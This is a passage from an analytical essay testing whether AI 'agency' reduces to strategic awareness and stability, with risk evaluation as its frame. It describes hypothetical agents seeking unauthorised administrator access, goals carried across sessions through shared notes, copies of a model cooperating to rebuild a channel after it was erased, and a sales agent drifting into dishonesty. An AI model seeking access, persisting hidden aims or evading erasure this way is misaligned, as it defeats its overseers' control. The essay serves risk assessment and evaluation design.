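That reply doesn't work when the difference is whether planning drives behaviour, which Carlsmith does list under agency. He points out that a language model may produce a decent business plan on request without having chosen its words by predicting their effects. Two models might both know that an administrator account would remove a limit on how many files they can open, and both keep working steadily on the same report. When one hits the limit, it works out that the account would help and tries to get it. The other has learned to wait and try again, and mentions the account only if asked. Only the first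 is likely to break into the account, even though both have the same knowledge and persistence.

A defender can answer that the second model isn't strategically aware, because Carlsmith's earlier definition requires a system to use its knowledge of power in making plans. The two models then differ in awareness and the equation holds, but only because this definition includes planning, which is a large part of what people mean by agency. An evaluator who uses it has to measure part of agency in order to measure awareness. Defining awareness as knowledge alone avoids this, but then the reduction wrongly gives the two models the same risk. This dilemma seems to be the most serious problem for the reduction, and rewording either definition doesn't remove it.

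### Danger without awareness or stability

A system probably does not need awareness to do serious harm against people's wishes. Ngo imagines an AI agent that plays the stock market very well without understanding how this affects society. It could gain a lot of influence over a market without knowing it. People could probably take that influence away more easily than if the agent were trying to keep it, but the damage in the meantime could be large.

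Stability is harder to judge because a goal can outlast every system that pursues it. Suppose a company runs an AI agent in one-hour sessions, and only a file of notes carries over between them. In an early session, the agent misunderstands its task and writes that the team must keep its access to the customer database. Each later agent that reads this note has a 90% chance of adopting the aim and passing it on.

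With one agent at a time, the aim has a 12% chance of surviving 20 handovers, since 0.9<sup>20</sup> is about 0.12. Suppose instead that three agents share the file in each session, that they fail independently, and that the aim survives when any of them passes it on. The chance of surviving one handover is then 1 − 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 99.9%, and the chance of surviving 20 is about 98%. But copies of one model tend to behave alike, and if all three always failed together, the chance of surviving 20 handovers would fall back to 12%. A test of a single agent couldn't distinguish these cases, because in each one it would show an agent that drops the aim one time in ten and stops running after an hour.

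Agents can work together without sharing a goal. Carlsmith distinguishes AI systems that cooperate because they have the same goal from those that cooperate because each expects to benefit from a deal. Copies of one model are more likely to share a goal, but he notes that each copy might seek power only for itself. A deal between such copies could keep a plan going for months even though none of them has the group's interests as a goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a partial example of a joint effort, since new runs rebuilt a shared channel after OpenAI had erased the old one.

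An unstable system can also become dangerous by drifting from one goal to another. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay about common arguments for AI catastrophe, observes that a system could have a series of inconsistent goals and still be very good at overcoming obstacles to each one. Suppose any goal a system adopts has a 5% chance of being harmful. A system that keeps one goal all year has a 5% chance of having a harmful goal during that year. A system that adopts a new goal every week has about a 93% chance of having at least one, because 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup> is about 0.93. On average, though, both systems spend 2.6 weeks of the year with a harmful goal.

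Which system is more dangerous depends on how long the harm takes to carry out. Deleting a company's records takes an afternoon, so the drifting system is much more likely to do it. Taking control of the company might require months of preparation, and the drifting system would abandon the attempt within a week. The equation allows for this because it doesn't specify whether more stability raises or lowers the risk. But since the effect of stability depends on the harm, a regulator couldn't make systems safer just by setting a maximum or minimum for stability.

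*Artificial Id* (2026) describes a kind of drift whose cause is easier to predict. If breaking a safety rule helps a system stay in operation, and the system adapts to whatever keeps it in operation, adaptation can gradually erode the rule. Suppose a shop keeps adjusting its AI sales agent and restores the previous version whenever sales fall. Versions that exaggerate a little sell more, so the shop keeps them. After a year, the agent is still selling furniture for the same shop but is no longer honest with customers, and the danger comes from this combination of stability and change.

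### Whether a wider "stability" is agency under another name

A defender of the reduction can respond to the example of three agents with shared notes by measuring the stability of the group. *Artificial Id* supports this approach, arguing that people should secure the continuing system, including what it stores and how it adapts, rather than one run of a model. In that example, the evaluator would test the agents and their notes together and find an aim that almost always survives.

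Measuring the whole group is a reasonable extension of the idea because it need not reintroduce the concept of agency. The evaluator can define the group as whatever shares a record or a communication channel, which an inspector can check from logs. The concept would return if the evaluator had to define the group by whether its members pursued a common goal.

Goal drift is harder for the reduction to explain. The system with a new goal every week isn't stable in any ordinary sense, so a defender of the reduction has to expand stability to include persistently overcoming obstacles to whatever the system is pursuing at the time. That is very close to agency. *The AI Risk Spectrum* defines agency as behaviour that consistently steers outcomes towards particular targets despite obstacles. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that success at long tasks probably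 requires a system to get past obstacles and then "reorient in some stable direction", and it treats this behaviour as wanting. If stability includes all of that, measuring stability already measures most of agency, and the reduction amounts only to the claim that agency adds nothing further.

The defender also needs to say what has to be stable. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes an assistant that makes sure a user gets to a meeting next Thursday and, in another session, investigates a scientific question. Each goal reaches beyond the conversation, but it comes from the prompt and disappears with it. The assistant's lasting disposition is to do what users ask. The essay argues that common stories of AI takeover require a system to prefer the same outcomes across contexts and plan to bring them about. A system can be coherent and good at overcoming obstacles without having such a preference.

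A stability test could give this assistant the same high score as a system whose goal in every context is to control as many computers as possible. Limiting the test to preferences about outcomes would distinguish them, but would also add consequentialism to the definition of stability. Again, the reduction becomes more accurate by including a part of agency it was supposed to replace.

### What an evaluator gains and loses

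The main reason to reduce agency to awareness and stability is that they should be easier to measure. This is at least partly true of stability, but the evidence is less encouraging for awareness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to a loss of control, and listed agency and situational awareness separately. Three of its authors independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered that property's full scope, and whether its results would apply outside the experiment.

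The review rated the case for agency "weakly plausible" and the case for situational awareness "weakly implausible". These labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not how likely the property is. The verdict on situational awareness depended on the scoring more than any other verdict did. It became "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and could have become "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. One reason is that a model may answer questions about itself correctly because it has memorised the answers. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025. Situational awareness also differs from strategic awareness, but there is no reason to expect strategic awareness to be easier to measure.

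Uuk and colleagues also say that they don't model how the properties act together, and without such a model nobody can check the equation. Researchers would have to score many systems on capability, awareness, stability and agency, then see whether agency still predicted harm among systems with similar scores on the other three. Serious harm is rare, so they would probably have to count something milder, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access during tests. That would make the study feasible, but the result might not apply to the worst outcomes.

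Some researchers would rather keep the properties together. In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) group agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning under the name "Property X". They accept that it is probably a cluster of linked characteristics and that it has no agreed definition or direct measure, but they expect experts to rate systems similarly. Their own ratings are none or low for AlphaFold, medium for CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, and high for Gato, a DeepMind model that could play video games and control a robot arm. Gato's rating may seem strange because hardly anyone feared it, but Matteucci and colleagues can reply that Property X is most dangerous when combined with great capability, just as a country's carbon emissions depend on both how much energy it generates and how dirty that energy is.

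Their best argument for treating the properties as a cluster is that each can increase the others. A system that gains resources becomes more capable, a more capable system tends to model the world better, and a system with a better model may find more ways to gain resources. A comment on *Decomposing agency* similarly points out that planning to improve one's own situational awareness is an important part of being an agent. This is a problem for the reduction even if the evaluator's measurements are perfect. Suppose two systems know equally little today about who controls their server, but one of them plans and tends to look for information that would help it. That system will probably know more next month, so agency helps predict future awareness that today's score does not reveal. The evaluator can repeat the measurements, but a system that learns within a single run may change before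 the next test.

More practically, the reduction ignores some changes developers might make to reduce risk. Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, which is meant to be safe because it has no preference about what happens, however much it knows about power. If safety scores were based on capability, awareness and stability, it could score as badly as an equally knowledgeable system planning to take over a data centre. If regulators used those scores, developers would have no reason to build the safer system. They might even make it less knowledgeable or less consistent to improve its score.

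The reduction may still work as an approximation among systems that are similar in other ways. Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents can plan, act on their plans, carry them out coherently and care about outcomes, at least in weak forms. If the systems being compared do these things to about the same degree, awareness and stability could account for much of the remaining difference in risk. A company choosing between two AI agents to manage its purchasing might learn a lot from their scores on awareness and stability, but it would learn much less from such scores when comparing one of those agents with a question-answering system.

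An evaluator can fill the gaps without measuring agency as a whole. The test in which an administrator account helps in some runs and is useless in others already gives some evidence of whether planning drives behaviour. A variation could test how far ahead a system plans. In 50 runs, according to the office's documents, the account would speed up the report the agent is writing now. In another 50, it would help only with reports due next month, which nobody has asked the agent to write. If the agent tries to get the account in 15 runs of the first group and none of the second, its planning seems to end with its task. If it tries in 15 runs of the first group and 12 of the second, it is probably either preparing for work beyond its assignment or collecting access out of habit. A third set of runs in which the account has no use would help to distinguish these two explanations.
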